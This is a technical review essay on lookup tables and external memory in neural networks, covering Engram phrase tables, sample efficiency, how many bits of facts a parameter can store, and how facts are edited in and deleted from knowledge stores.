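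Two other findings raise doubts about the 20–25% figure. Cheng and colleagues used the same training settings for every split, but Kocur's gains shrank by 34–54% when each kind of model had its own best learning rate. Cheng and colleagues also chose the split by its loss. Alibaba's Qwen team found in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) that, with a fixed number of parameters, the split with the lowest loss didn't have the best benchmark scores. As the team enlarged the table, the loss kept falling but the scores levelled off.

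### Why a phrase table might help with reasoning

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the work that a table saves. An ordinary model needs several layers to recognise a name. In an example they take from earlier research, a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". It represents "Wales" as a country in the United Kingdom in the first two layers, as a royal title by the fourth, and as Diana only in the sixth. If a table supplies this information at the second layer, the model can use the later layers for other work.

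The Engram paper concludes from two tests that its lookup table in effect makes the model deeper. The first test applied the model's output step to each intermediate layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. With Engram, the early layers were already closer to the final prediction. The second test compared hidden states between two 27-billion-parameter models, one with Engram and one without a table. Layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled layer 12 of the other model.

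That is somewhat overstated. The second test used hidden states at the last token of names, where a phrase table should help most, so the seven-layer gap probably doesn't apply to every token. Similar hidden states also don't necessarily mean that the model has done the same computation. Still, Zheng and colleagues saw the same shift with their own table, and the explanation fits the pattern of gains better than fact storage does.

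The best position for the table also supports this. When Cheng and colleagues tried a single Engram module at each layer of a 12-layer model, the second layer worked best and later layers were progressively worse. Lample and colleagues had found almost the opposite for product keys. In their six-layer model, the first layer was worst and the fifth was best. A product-key layer apparently needs a query built by earlier layers, while Engram is most useful before the backbone has combined the words of the phrase.

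Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table also helps attention, which has more capacity for distant text when the table handles neighbouring words. In a test of finding several items in a long text, the Engram model scored 97.0%. A model that had no table but had reached the same loss in its main training scored 84.2%.

### What breaks when the table is off

Cheng and colleagues focus their discussion of the Engram removal test on the two extremes, factual recall and reading comprehension. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, also reports their results for the other groups.

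| Tests | Share of score kept |
|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 81–93% |
| Common sense | 81–85% |
| Reasoning that needs knowledge | 72–78% |
| Code | 58–76% |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 36–67% |
| Factual recall | 29–44% |

The mathematics results don't fit a clean split between facts in the table and reasoning in the backbone. The model kept only 36% of its MATH score, a smaller share than it kept on some factual benchmarks. Kellogg suggests that the table may supply some of the know-how needed for a problem, such as when to use a formula. Alternatively, slight damage may compound over a long solution. If each step of a ten-step solution became 10% less likely to succeed, the whole solution would be only about 35% as likely to succeed as before.

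With the table switched off, the model kept 62% of its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English, but only 44% on MGSM, a selection of the same problems translated into ten other languages. Because the mathematics is the same, the extra loss probably comes from reading and writing those languages. Switching off the table therefore seems to impair basic language processing too, which would also lower scores on tests of factual recall.

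The test also lacks a score from an ordinary model, the comparison that made the results of Zhao and colleagues easier to interpret. Kocur makes this comparison for Chorus with a 688-question quiz on which guessing would get about 2% right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Backbone | Ordinary model | With tables | Tables set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 million | 12.3 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
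| 107 million | 16.1 | 21.1 | 4.5 |
| 204 million | 23.0 | 21.8 | 5.4 |
| 349 million | 23.3 | 24.0 | 6.7 |

With its tables set to zero, each model did much worse than an ordinary model of the same size. This is what we would expect if training had stored facts in the tables that would otherwise have gone into the backbone. At the two largest sizes, the model with tables held about as much knowledge as the ordinary one, so on this reading the tables changed where facts were stored without adding more. But Kocur warns, much as Cheng and colleagues did, that setting the tables to zero also changes the input to every layer.

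The damage caused by disabling a lookup table can be a misleading sign of what the table stores, as an experiment on images shows. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, added Engram to a model that generates pictures token by token. They measured quality by FID, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). Switching off the table in the trained model ruined the pictures, raising FID from 4.9 to 115. Filling the table with random numbers after training also wrecked the model's predictions. But when they trained a model from the start with a table of fixed random numbers, FID was only 0.10 worse than with a learned table. The model had come to depend on the extra input from the table, but hardly at all on what training had stored in it.

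The experiment shows that a removal test can't distinguish a table that stores information from one the network has merely come to rely on. A language model may well use its table differently from these image models. Generating a picture of a dog doesn't require recalling a fact such as a birthplace, and every image model with a table made slightly worse pictures than a plain model of the same total size. A language model trained with a fixed random table would therefore be a much better control. If it recalled facts as well as Engram does, the learned rows could hardly be the main store.

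Another remedy would be to switch off the table for part of the training text, so that the backbone learns to work without it. Ghosal and colleagues do something similar with their memorisation sinks. With an ordinary loss, however, switching off the table would also push the backbone more strongly towards memorising the facts itself.

Some models hardly use their tables. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on two models called Metis-1.6, describes an Engram-style table that the models learned to ignore. After all training, the average gate value was at most 0.0141, and the table changed the hidden state by less than 1%. The report calls removing the memory "close to free". One explanation it gives is that the early layers already combined neighbouring tokens in another way, which left little for the table to do. This fits the idea that Engram's main benefit is to save the early layers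 work.

The report also lists collisions, in which common and rare phrases share a row, as a cause. Other evidence suggests that collisions matter less than expected. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), a design called Engram-Nine gave the most frequent phrases their own rows, but this did not improve loss for the same number of parameters. Another design, *FactorEngram* (2026), instead built its entries from a shared set of vectors and improved quality. In a store of facts, putting two unrelated entries in one slot would be a serious error. These models work despite so much sharing, which suggests that their rows work together and aren't separate records. Sharing also makes editing harder, so *EngramEdit* (2026) keeps its changes outside the trained table.

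*Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026) found that when a model used a lookup table for scientific reasoning, the table helped with some inputs and hurt with others.

On this evidence, Engram's table probably holds a substantial part of what the model needs to recognise names and recall associated facts. The backbone still has to work out which fact answers a question, and it probably holds many facts of its own because it trains with the ordinary loss. Engram separates facts from the backbone much less completely than a limited memory language model does.

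### Tables in released models

Developers have adopted phrase tables mainly because they take few resources to run. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which the Qwen team released in 2026, has a main network of 125 billion parameters and a table of another 51 billion. At 16 bits per number, the table takes up 95.4 GiB, more than many graphics processors can hold. But the model reads only 16 rows of 160 numbers from it for each token, or about 5 kilobytes.

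The table can sit in the computer's ordinary memory because the row numbers depend only on the tokens. Once the model has a token, a program can work out which rows it will need and fetch them while the graphics processor computes the first layer, so they arrive in time for the second layer, where this model uses them. Experts are much harder to store this way. A router chooses them from the hidden state, so the program can't know which ones to fetch until the earlier layers have finished, and each expert is far larger than a few rows. A product-key layer has the same timing problem, since its query also comes from the hidden state.

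The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, tested this arrangement on four graphics processors with up to four requests at a time. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* reports that moving the table to ordinary memory changed the speed by less than 0.1% and freed about 23 GiB on each processor, which left room for the attention keys and values of 79% more tokens.

The Qwen team reports that the model beat a predecessor with 397 billion parameters on eight of 14 benchmarks, using about a ninth of the training computation. The team also changed the attention layers, the way information passes between layers, and the training method, so this result doesn't show how much the table contributed.

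Qwen4-35B-A3B followed in December 2026. According to Kellogg, it has 35 billion parameters in its main network and 20.5 billion in a table of about 41 GB, which can be stored in ordinary memory or even on a solid-state drive. Like its predecessor, the model reads 16 table rows per token.

The developers of Metis are also still pursuing the idea. For the next version, they plan a table of 50 billion parameters, which would take up about 12 GB when compressed to less than two bits per parameter. They intend it to hold rare facts without using any of the graphics processor memory that the network needs.

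## Does a memory let a network learn from fewer examples?

Gradient descent has to write every row of a table like Engram's, just as it sets every other weight. A network with a working memory or an external store can use a fact after a single write. People call this better "sample efficiency", but the phrase covers three different claims:

- The network needs fewer examples to learn a new task.
- It needs to meet a fact fewer times before it can recall it.
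- It needs fewer parameters to answer the same questions.

The best-known evidence for the first claim dates from 2016 and 2017, and methods without an external memory have since done as well. The second claim has the strongest support. The third is true for small models but matters less for large ones.

### New characters from one or two examples

Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, used Omniglot, a collection of about 1,600 handwritten characters with only 20 drawings of each. In each episode they picked five characters, numbered them at random and showed the network 50 drawings of them, one at a time. The network had to give the character's number as each drawing appeared, and it received the correct number with the next drawing.

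The delay forced the network to hold on to a drawing until its label arrived and then store the two together. The researchers also renumbered the characters for every episode, so a character labeled 3 in one episode might be labeled 5 in the next. Since no fixed pairing of characters and labels could be learned in the weights, the network could only learn to store each drawing with its label, match new drawings against the stored ones and return the label of the best match.

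The network used a Neural Turing Machine's memory without the shifting between neighbouring slots. It wrote either to the slot it had just read or to the one that had gone unused the longest, as Sparse Access Memory does. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on characters it had never seen. The table shows the percentage of correct answers the first, second, third, fifth and tenth time a character appeared in an episode.

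| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with memory | 36.4 | 82.8 | 91.0 | 94.9 | 98.1 |
| LSTM | 24.4 | 49.5 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Feed-forward network | 24.4 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| People | 34.5 | 57.3 | 70.1 | 81.4 | 92.4 |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The network with memory did better than that even on a character's first appearance, apparently because a drawing that matches nothing in memory probably has a number that hasn't come up yet. The comparison with people is informal, and the people tested weren't allowed to take notes or look back at earlier drawings.

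The network had to learn which differences between drawings to ignore, as well as store the examples. In a harder version of the task, with 15 characters and random five-letter labels, it got 62.6% right on a character's second appearance. A program that kept every earlier drawing and gave the label of the nearest one got 32.7%, even with unlimited memory and learned features for comparing drawings. The same network got only 35.4% with standard Neural Turing Machine addressing, so the way it wrote to memory mattered too.

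The saving applies only to each new set of characters. Learning the procedure took 100,000 episodes of 50 drawings, or five million drawings counting repeats. Santoro and colleagues wiped the memory between episodes. When they didn't, old labels interfered with new ones and the network learned the five-character task much more slowly, although it performed well in a version with ten characters.

Omniglot is now too easy to separate good methods from one another. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, compared each new image directly with a small set of labelled ones and reached 93.8% from one example per character. Two years later, *Memory Matching Networks for One-Shot Image Recognition* (2018) reported 99.28% with five characters to choose from and 97.16% with 20. (These tests supply all the labelled examples at once, so the scores aren't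 comparable with those in the table.)

A network can also learn from few examples without an external memory. On an archived leaderboard, *Few-Shot Image Classification on OMNIGLOT*, a network with a memory module scores 99.6% when given five examples of each of five characters, while MAML, which has no external memory, scores 99.9%. MAML trains starting weights that a few steps of gradient descent can adapt to a new task. Language models now do something closer to Santoro and colleagues' procedure when a prompt contains a few worked examples. Attention reads the examples as keys and values, and the weights stay fixed.

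### A table of experience for Atari games

Programs that learn by trial and error are especially slow to learn. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) reports that the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method at the time, needed over 200 hours of play to match the scores a person reaches on Atari games after two hours. A DQN's weights store its estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. Gradient descent has to change those weights in small steps to avoid damaging what the network has already learned, so one very successful move changes the estimates only slightly.

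Pritzel and colleagues put the estimates in a table instead, with a separate table for each action. A network turns the current screen into a vector $h$, which serves as the query. The program finds the 50 nearest keys $h_i$ in each table, averages their values, and usually takes the action with the highest average. The shares are

$$w_i=\frac{k(h,h_i)}{\sum_j k(h,h_j)},\qquad k(h,h_i)=\frac{1}{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2+0.001}$$

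The program later adds the screen to the table for the action it took. The stored value is the reward it collected over the next 100 steps plus an estimate of the reward after that.

Suppose a table holds two entries, with values of 10 and 2, at squared distances of 1 and 3 from the current screen. Their shares are about 0.75 and 0.25, so the estimate is 8. The program takes the action, ends up with a reward of 50 and stores it. If it meets exactly the same screen again, the new entry is at distance zero and has nearly all the share. The estimate rises to 49.9, so one experience has changed the program's behaviour without any change to the weights.

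The table below gives the median score over 57 games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. Prioritised Replay is an improved DQN that trains more often on surprising experiences. A million frames is about 4.6 hours of play.

| Frames | DQN | Prioritised Replay | Neural Episodic Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.7% | −2.4% | 16.7% |
| 4 million | 2.4% | 2.7% | 36.0% |
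| 10 million | 15.7% | 22.4% | 54.6% |
| 20 million | 26.8% | 38.6% | 72.0% |
| 40 million | 52.7% | 89.0% | 83.3% |

The early lead was large but had disappeared by 40 million frames, or 185 hours. Three rival methods already had higher mean scores at 20 million frames, though a few games with huge scores can dominate the mean.

The table of experience may not explain all of the early lead. Neural Episodic Control also learned from 100 steps of reward at a time and used the games' true scores, whereas DQN limited every reward to between −1 and 1. An older table method, whose keys came from a fixed random formula, scored 12.8% after a million frames. Most of the early advantage therefore didn't depend on learning good keys, though learned keys helped more later.

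Researchers soon used such tables to aid ordinary networks. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) argued that tables generalise poorly to new situations and that tables and networks complement each other, and *Faster Deep Q-learning using Neural Episodic Control* (2018) used a table to speed up a DQN's training. EfficientZero, which took a different approach, later set the record for fast learning. In 2021, it passed the median human score on a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play by learning to predict what would happen next in each game.

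### How often must a model meet a fact?

For language models, the number of examples matters most for rare facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of quiz questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counted if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that only a third of the relevant documents contained enough information to answer the question, so ten relevant documents may include only three or four that state the fact.

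Two further results make it unlikely that rare questions are just harder. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the sampled questions that had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model hadn't learned those facts either.

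Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on questions with few relevant training documents rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. They extrapolated that BLOOM would need over $10^{18}$ parameters to match people, though they give the figure as $10^{15}$ in their introduction. Both figures are at least thousands of times larger than any model they tested, so the extrapolation shows only that accuracy improves slowly with size.

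Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, which introduced PopQA. On PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions, a model with six billion parameters got about 15% right, compared with 16% for one with 20 billion and 19% for a version of GPT-3. Some of those answers were probably guesses, since a name often indicates a nationality. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Kandpal and colleagues took their rare questions from datasets that mostly ask about well-known subjects. Larger models learn moderately rare facts, but models must be much larger still to learn the rarest ones.

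These models are several generations old, and current ones store far more knowledge, but the problem remains. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys how models still lose or distort rare knowledge during training and use.

Retrieval reduces a model's disadvantage on rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy was highest on the rarest facts, as it was for people. This is the best case, since a real system has to find the passage. With three passages from a BM25 word search, models still improved at every level of rarity, and most on the rare facts. The search did slightly worse on rare facts, so accuracy still depended somewhat on the number of relevant documents.

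In tests by Mallen and colleagues, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved paragraph beat GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. Across all of PopQA, retrieval corrected GPT-3's answer to 17% of questions but spoiled a correct answer to 10%. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the corrected questions and only 14% of the spoiled ones, so most of the new errors came from bad search results. Using retrieval only for less popular subjects raised the best accuracy to 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best system that treated all questions alike.

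A store can also reduce the amount of text a model needs in training. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, an early version of their paper on limited memory models, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) report that their model had lower perplexity than an ordinary model throughout training. Feldman and colleagues found that their 360-million-parameter model had lower perplexity on Simple English Wikipedia than a model of the same size trained on 40 times as much text, though that test favours models with a store.

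### How many bits fit in a parameter?

Picking one of $N$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so a date of birth with 16,800 possibilities carries about 14 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented facts and estimated that a model can store about two bits per parameter when each fact appears about 1,000 times in training, and about one bit per parameter when each fact appears 100 times.

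Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher estimate, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training models on random strings. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. Suppose a string has 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so that writing it down takes $64\times 11=704$ bits. If the trained model gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, encoding the string with the model's predictions takes only one bit per token, or 64 bits. The model must therefore hold the other 640. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over larger and larger datasets until the total stopped rising. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 increased capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of a parameter's precision doesn't hold memorised data.

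Estimates vary with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter when models memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per parameter for one 1.5-billion-parameter model, counting only the small set of added weights that LoRA trains. The paper describes its estimates as lower bounds, partly because its measure ignores strings the adapter has only partly learned.

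The 3.6-bit and 2-bit figures come from experiments that measured different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the first as a refinement of the earlier second. A model only has to reproduce a sequence to continue a random string, but to recall a fact it has to connect a value with the right name and relation, which it learns from text whose wording also takes up capacity. The amount of training also differed. Two bits is probably the better guide for a store of facts.

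Zhao and colleagues extracted 54.6 million triples from Wikipedia. If each carried 30 bits, as it would if its value were one of about a billion equally likely possibilities, the triples would hold 1.64 billion bits in total.

| Estimate from | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.78 | 2.1 billion |
| Invented facts | 2 | 820 million |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 455 million |

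At two bits per parameter, the facts alone would need more than twice as many parameters as Zhao and colleagues' largest model has. This estimate assumes 30 bits per triple, which may well be too high, since many values are easy to guess from the name or from other facts. At 8 bits per triple, the facts would need about 220 million parameters.

For larger models, the number of times each fact appears during training is probably a tighter limit than space. A model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, over eight times what these triples need, though it also has to store everything else it learns. Models of that size still miss many rare facts in Wikipedia. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated that a model could memorise every fact in Wikidata with about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Developers have already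 built models that large, but 100 passes over all their training text would be extremely expensive.

### Learning a lookup rule once

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove that a model without a store can recall only so many facts. Their argument is a count. A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each can take at most $2^{bP}$ different forms. Each possible set of facts needs a different form, because two models that answer every question alike can't both be right about different facts. If there are $|\mathcal N|$ names and attribute $a$ has $|\mathcal V_a|$ possible values, it follows that

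$$P\ \ge\ \frac{|\mathcal N|}{b}\sum_a \log_2|\mathcal V_a|$$

The experiments used four attributes: birthplace (7 values), date of birth (16,800), address (213) and occupation (100). Specifying all four takes 31.2 bits per person. Storing them for a thousand people therefore takes at least 31,200 bits, or 15,600 parameters if each can hold two bits. This bound assumes that every combination of facts is equally likely. Real facts are partly predictable from one another, which lowers the number of parameters per fact, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of facts that can't be predicted.

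A second theorem covers a model that can query a database. The model has to identify which attribute the question is about, write the start of the query, copy the name into it, and then copy the returned value into the answer. Copying works the same way for any name, so the model doesn't need to have learned the names. Houliston and colleagues show that a transformer with at most eight layers can do this. The number of parameters it needs grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and doesn't depend on how many people are in the database.

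The contrast is real, but "unbounded" recall somewhat overstates it. The theorem doesn't count the size of the database, which still has to store every bit that the weights no longer hold. It also assumes fixed sentence templates and a database that always returns the right value. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent might not find them.

The experiments address that last point, at least on a tiny scale. Houliston and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, and looked for the smallest that could recall 95% of the facts. Without a database, the number of parameters needed was roughly

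$$P\approx 8.14\times(\text{number of facts})+5{,}171$$

so 1,000 facts took about 13,000 parameters and 10,000 facts would take about 87,000. A fact here averages 7.8 bits, which works out at about one bit per extra parameter.

With a database, the number of parameters needed stopped growing at about 1,000 facts. Models trained on fewer facts learned queries for the particular names in training, and on a new database they did worse than a model that gave the same answer to every question. Models trained on more facts learned the general lookup rule and could use new databases. So a model has to learn the rule only once, but it needs enough different examples to make the rule easier to learn than a separate query for each name. Santoro and colleagues achieved the same effect by shuffling the labels.

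Houliston and colleagues also report that teaching existing language models to use a database works better than training new facts into their weights and does less damage to their other abilities.

### Where the costs go

A system with a store still has to process every fact, but other programs do some of the work. For limited memory models, much of the extra work is annotation. The annotators also learned from much larger models, GPT-4o in one case and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the other, whose training text isn't counted in the comparison. Annotation is partly one-off work, though, since several models can train on the same annotated text.

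Searching by vector adds further work, since the model also has to learn to produce useful queries. To add new documents to a store like that of Feldman and colleagues, a program has to mark the facts and run the language model over the text to compute the keys. Their larger store has about 2.2 billion entries. If each key took 240 bytes after compression, the keys alone would take up 528 GB, while the 360-million-parameter model takes up less than 1 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Disk space is much cheaper than a graphics processor's memory, so the store can still be worth the money.

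Retrieval also adds time to each answer. Each lookup by Feldman and colleagues' model requires a search and one extra generation step, and the model must then read the returned snippet. Ordinary retrieval adds whole passages to the prompt. In tests by Mallen and colleagues, a single retrieved paragraph nearly doubled the time a six-billion-parameter model took to answer. If people ask about a fact constantly, training it into the weights once may take less computing time than looking it up for every question.

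## Can a fact in an external store be changed or deleted cleanly?

Training a popular fact into the weights may save computing time, but it makes the fact hard to change. With an external store, a program can write a new value and the next lookup will return it. In *Mixture-of-Memories*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest case with two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They picked 200 questions that each model got wrong, wrote the correct answers into an empty store and asked the same questions again. Accuracy rose from 0.5% to 99.5% for one model and to 100% for the other. They also asked 400 questions the models could already answer, and only one answer changed. The release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name* went from 2017 to "May 11, 2018", a date that belonged to a different question.

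A single write works well, at least in a small store and with the original wording. It is harder to update other entries that depend on the changed fact, and to remove copies of the old fact elsewhere in the store or in the weights.

### What one edit leaves behind

Suppose a store holds the entries below about invented people. Someone discovers that Anna Berg's husband is Paul Roth, not Tomas Lind, and corrects the first entry.

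| Entry before the edit | State after the edit |
|---|---|
| (Anna Berg, spouse, Tomas Lind) | Corrected to Paul Roth |
| (Tomas Lind, spouse, Anna Berg) | Now wrong |
| (A. Berg, married to, Tomas Lind) | Now wrong |
| (Anna Berg, mother-in-law, Eva Lind) | Now wrong |
| (Paul Roth, mother, Greta Roth) | Still right |
| (Anna Berg, born in, Oslo) | Still right |

The store also lacks an entry for Paul Roth's wife. The system will answer correctly about Anna's husband but wrongly about Tomas's wife. Its answer about Anna's mother-in-law depends on how it finds it. If it looks up Anna's husband and then his mother, it gets Greta Roth without any further edits. If it finds the stored mother-in-law entry, it gets Eva Lind. A store is therefore easier to correct if it leaves out facts that follow from others, but then the model has to do more reasoning for each question.

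The right set of changes also depends on why the value changed. Suppose Anna Berg's spouse is changed from Tomas to Paul, and the store also contains (Nora Lind, mother, Anna Berg). If Anna divorced Tomas and married Paul, the entry about Nora should stay. If the store had confused two women called Anna Berg, that entry may be wrong too, because Nora may be the other woman's daughter. The triples don't contain the information needed to tell these cases apart.

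### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark to check for such consequences. It has 4,000 edits based on facts from Wikidata. (The abstract gives 5,000, but the paper's breakdown adds up to 4,000.) Half the edits use true facts that people had recently added to Wikidata. The rest, which cover either random or popular subjects, replace a true value with a false one of the same type, such as London as the capital of France. For each of 54 relations, the researchers wrote rules for what else should change. For instance, if someone's mother changes, their siblings, aunts and uncles may change too.

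They compared methods for editing a model's weights against stating the new fact in the prompt, which is a fair stand-in for an external store whose search always succeeds. The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-3 answered correctly when the new fact was in its prompt. The questions about Anna Berg are illustrations.

| What the test checks | Example | Recent | Random | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
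| Logical consequences | Who is Paul Roth's wife? | 33.3 | 69.0 | 31.0 |
| Facts about the new value | What is Anna's husband's job? | 100 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| Facts that lead to the subject | Who is the husband of the founder of Anna's firm? | 91.3 | 89.7 | 65.6 |
| Other names for the subject | Who is A. Berg's husband? | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Other values of the relation | After adding a brother, who are her other siblings? | 100 | 100 | 100 |
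| Unrelated facts | Where was Anna born? | 73.1 | 100 | 83.8 |

GPT-3 did worst on logical consequences, which include the inverse triple. In a sample of 100 of these questions, it declined to answer 49, so many of its failures weren't old answers.

Editing the weights worked less well overall, with average scores of 38% to 66% across models. On the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, stating the fact in the prompt beat ROME, a leading weight-editing method, by 29 points. ROME also did much worse on the logical consequences of an edit when the subject was popular. On one model it scored 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, probably because popular subjects have many more related facts.

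These scores leave out some of the difficulty. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and background facts the model already knew. They also didn't check whether an edit disturbed distant facts, such as the population of Poland after a change to the capital of France.

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests one kind of consequence in more depth, with multi-hop questions whose answers should change after an edit. Models with edited weights could recall the new fact but failed on these questions. The paper's alternative, MeLLo, keeps the weights fixed and puts all the changed facts in an external memory. To answer "Who is the mother of Anna Berg's husband?", it would work as follows:

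1. The language model splits off the first smaller question, "Who is Anna Berg's husband?", and answers from its weights, perhaps with "Tomas Lind".
2. The system retrieves the closest stored fact, which names Paul Roth, and the model checks whether this contradicts its answer. It does, so the model switches to Paul Roth.
3. The model asks who Paul Roth's mother is. If no stored fact contradicts its answer, it keeps that answer.

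MeLLo did much better than weight editing on models with at least six billion parameters, though each new kind of task needs hand-written prompts. Its store holds only corrections, and all other knowledge still comes from the weights. The approach therefore works only if the weights can supply the other facts in the chain, in this example the name of Paul Roth's mother.

The usual scoring is generous. According to *LLM-Based Multi-Hop Question Answering with Knowledge Graph Integration in Evolving Environments* (2024), each test case has three versions of the same question, and a model passes if it answers any one of them correctly. A model with an independent 50% chance of answering each version correctly would pass 87.5% of the time. But the test is also demanding, because researchers can apply up to 3,000 edits at once, and a memory-based system then has to find the right one.

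Later work has mostly used small, old models. The 2024 paper focuses on GPT-J (six billion parameters) and Vicuna (seven billion), and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) still uses GPT-J. Current models are much better at reasoning over facts in a prompt, so they would probably score far above GPT-3 on both benchmarks. But better reasoning wouldn't fix a stale entry, and if the search returns the old mother-in-law triple, a capable model may repeat it just as readily.

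### Deleting invented authors

Deleting a fact should leave a model as it would have been had it never learned the fact. TOFU, the benchmark on which both limited memory designs could forget authors, tests this. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. In the version that both research groups used, the model has to forget 5% of them, which is 10 authors and 200 questions. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have read about them elsewhere, so researchers can train a comparison model on the other 190 authors and check whether the two models behave alike.

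The main measure, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test on the models' responses to the 200 questions. A p-value below 0.05 means that a difference this large would occur less than one time in 20 if the models behaved the same, so a deletion passes if the value is above 0.05. A second measure, model utility, covers real authors, general world facts and the remaining invented authors.

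Zhao and colleagues compared deleting entries to negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely. Deleting the entries passed the test without reducing utility, while NPO lowered utility and damaged knowledge of authors the model should have kept. Other training-based methods either failed to forget or ruined the model. Feldman and colleagues got similar results with their vector-based design, running NPO five times to allow for chance. They applied NPO to a ready-made model of the same size but with different training, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. Deletion has an advantage because it changes no weights, so it can't damage anything else they hold. It also doesn't need the data about the other authors.

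Passing the test doesn't show that every fact has gone. TOFU uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which sorts each model's scores and finds the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. With 200 questions per model, the gap has to reach about

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{200+200}{200\times200}}=0.136$$

before the p-value falls below 0.05. If a model still remembered the answers to 10 of the 200 questions, this would widen the gap by at most 0.05, and the model would normally pass. That could be unacceptable if the 10 answers were someone's medical details.

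Deleting an entry also removes only what the store held. Loss masking covers only the values, so the weights may still encode that a person exists and has, for example, a criminal record entry, even after the details are deleted.

### Deleted facts that come back

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested individual facts instead of relying on one p-value. They used the 382-million-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues released. They queried the model about each fact three times, first with the store intact, then after deleting the fact with lookups still on, and finally with lookups off. When they deleted a fact, they also deleted every triple that stated it under a known alternative name. They made 12,228 of these comparisons, using six prompt wordings.

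Besides facts from the released store, they used small stores about countries, politicians and sports, designed to make deletion harder in different ways. The table gives the approximate percentage of exact answers.

| Contents of the store | Before deletion | After deletion, lookups on |
|---|---|---|
| Released store | 46 | 0.7 |
| Plain facts | 33 | 3.7 |
| Facts under alternative names only | 33 | 6.2 |
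| Plain facts and similar ones with other answers | 46 | 7.2 |
| Plain facts and related ones with the same answer | 33 | 13.6 |

In the last kind of store, deleting (United States, capital, Washington, D.C.) left (Government of United States, seat of government, Washington, D.C.) in place. The search returned that entry, and the model gave the deleted answer. The model's score after deletion was 13.6%, roughly two-fifths of its original score of about 33%. Similar entries can also lead to a new error. In a store that still listed the country's largest city, the model named New York City as the capital.

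Even the plain stores returned 3.7% of the deleted answers. This may be partly coincidence, since the closest remaining entry can have the same value, as when two politicians belong to the same party.

The search settings probably raised these rates. When no entry was similar enough to the query, the program in this audit returned the closest one anyway, whereas the original design returns "unknown". A strict cut-off would prevent some wrong matches, but not those with entries as close as the one about the seat of government. On the other hand, a larger store would contain more near matches, and Raeesi and Roed leave an audit of the full store to future work.

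With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time. They conclude that the weights hold almost none of these facts, but the figure is suspiciously low, because guessing alone should get more than one answer in a thousand right on questions about famous politicians and sports stars. In their example of this condition, the lookup returns "unknown", and the model may be repeating that because it was trained to copy whatever a lookup returns. In Zhao and colleagues' own removal test, the same model still completed many T-REx statements correctly, which is a better guide to what remains in the weights.

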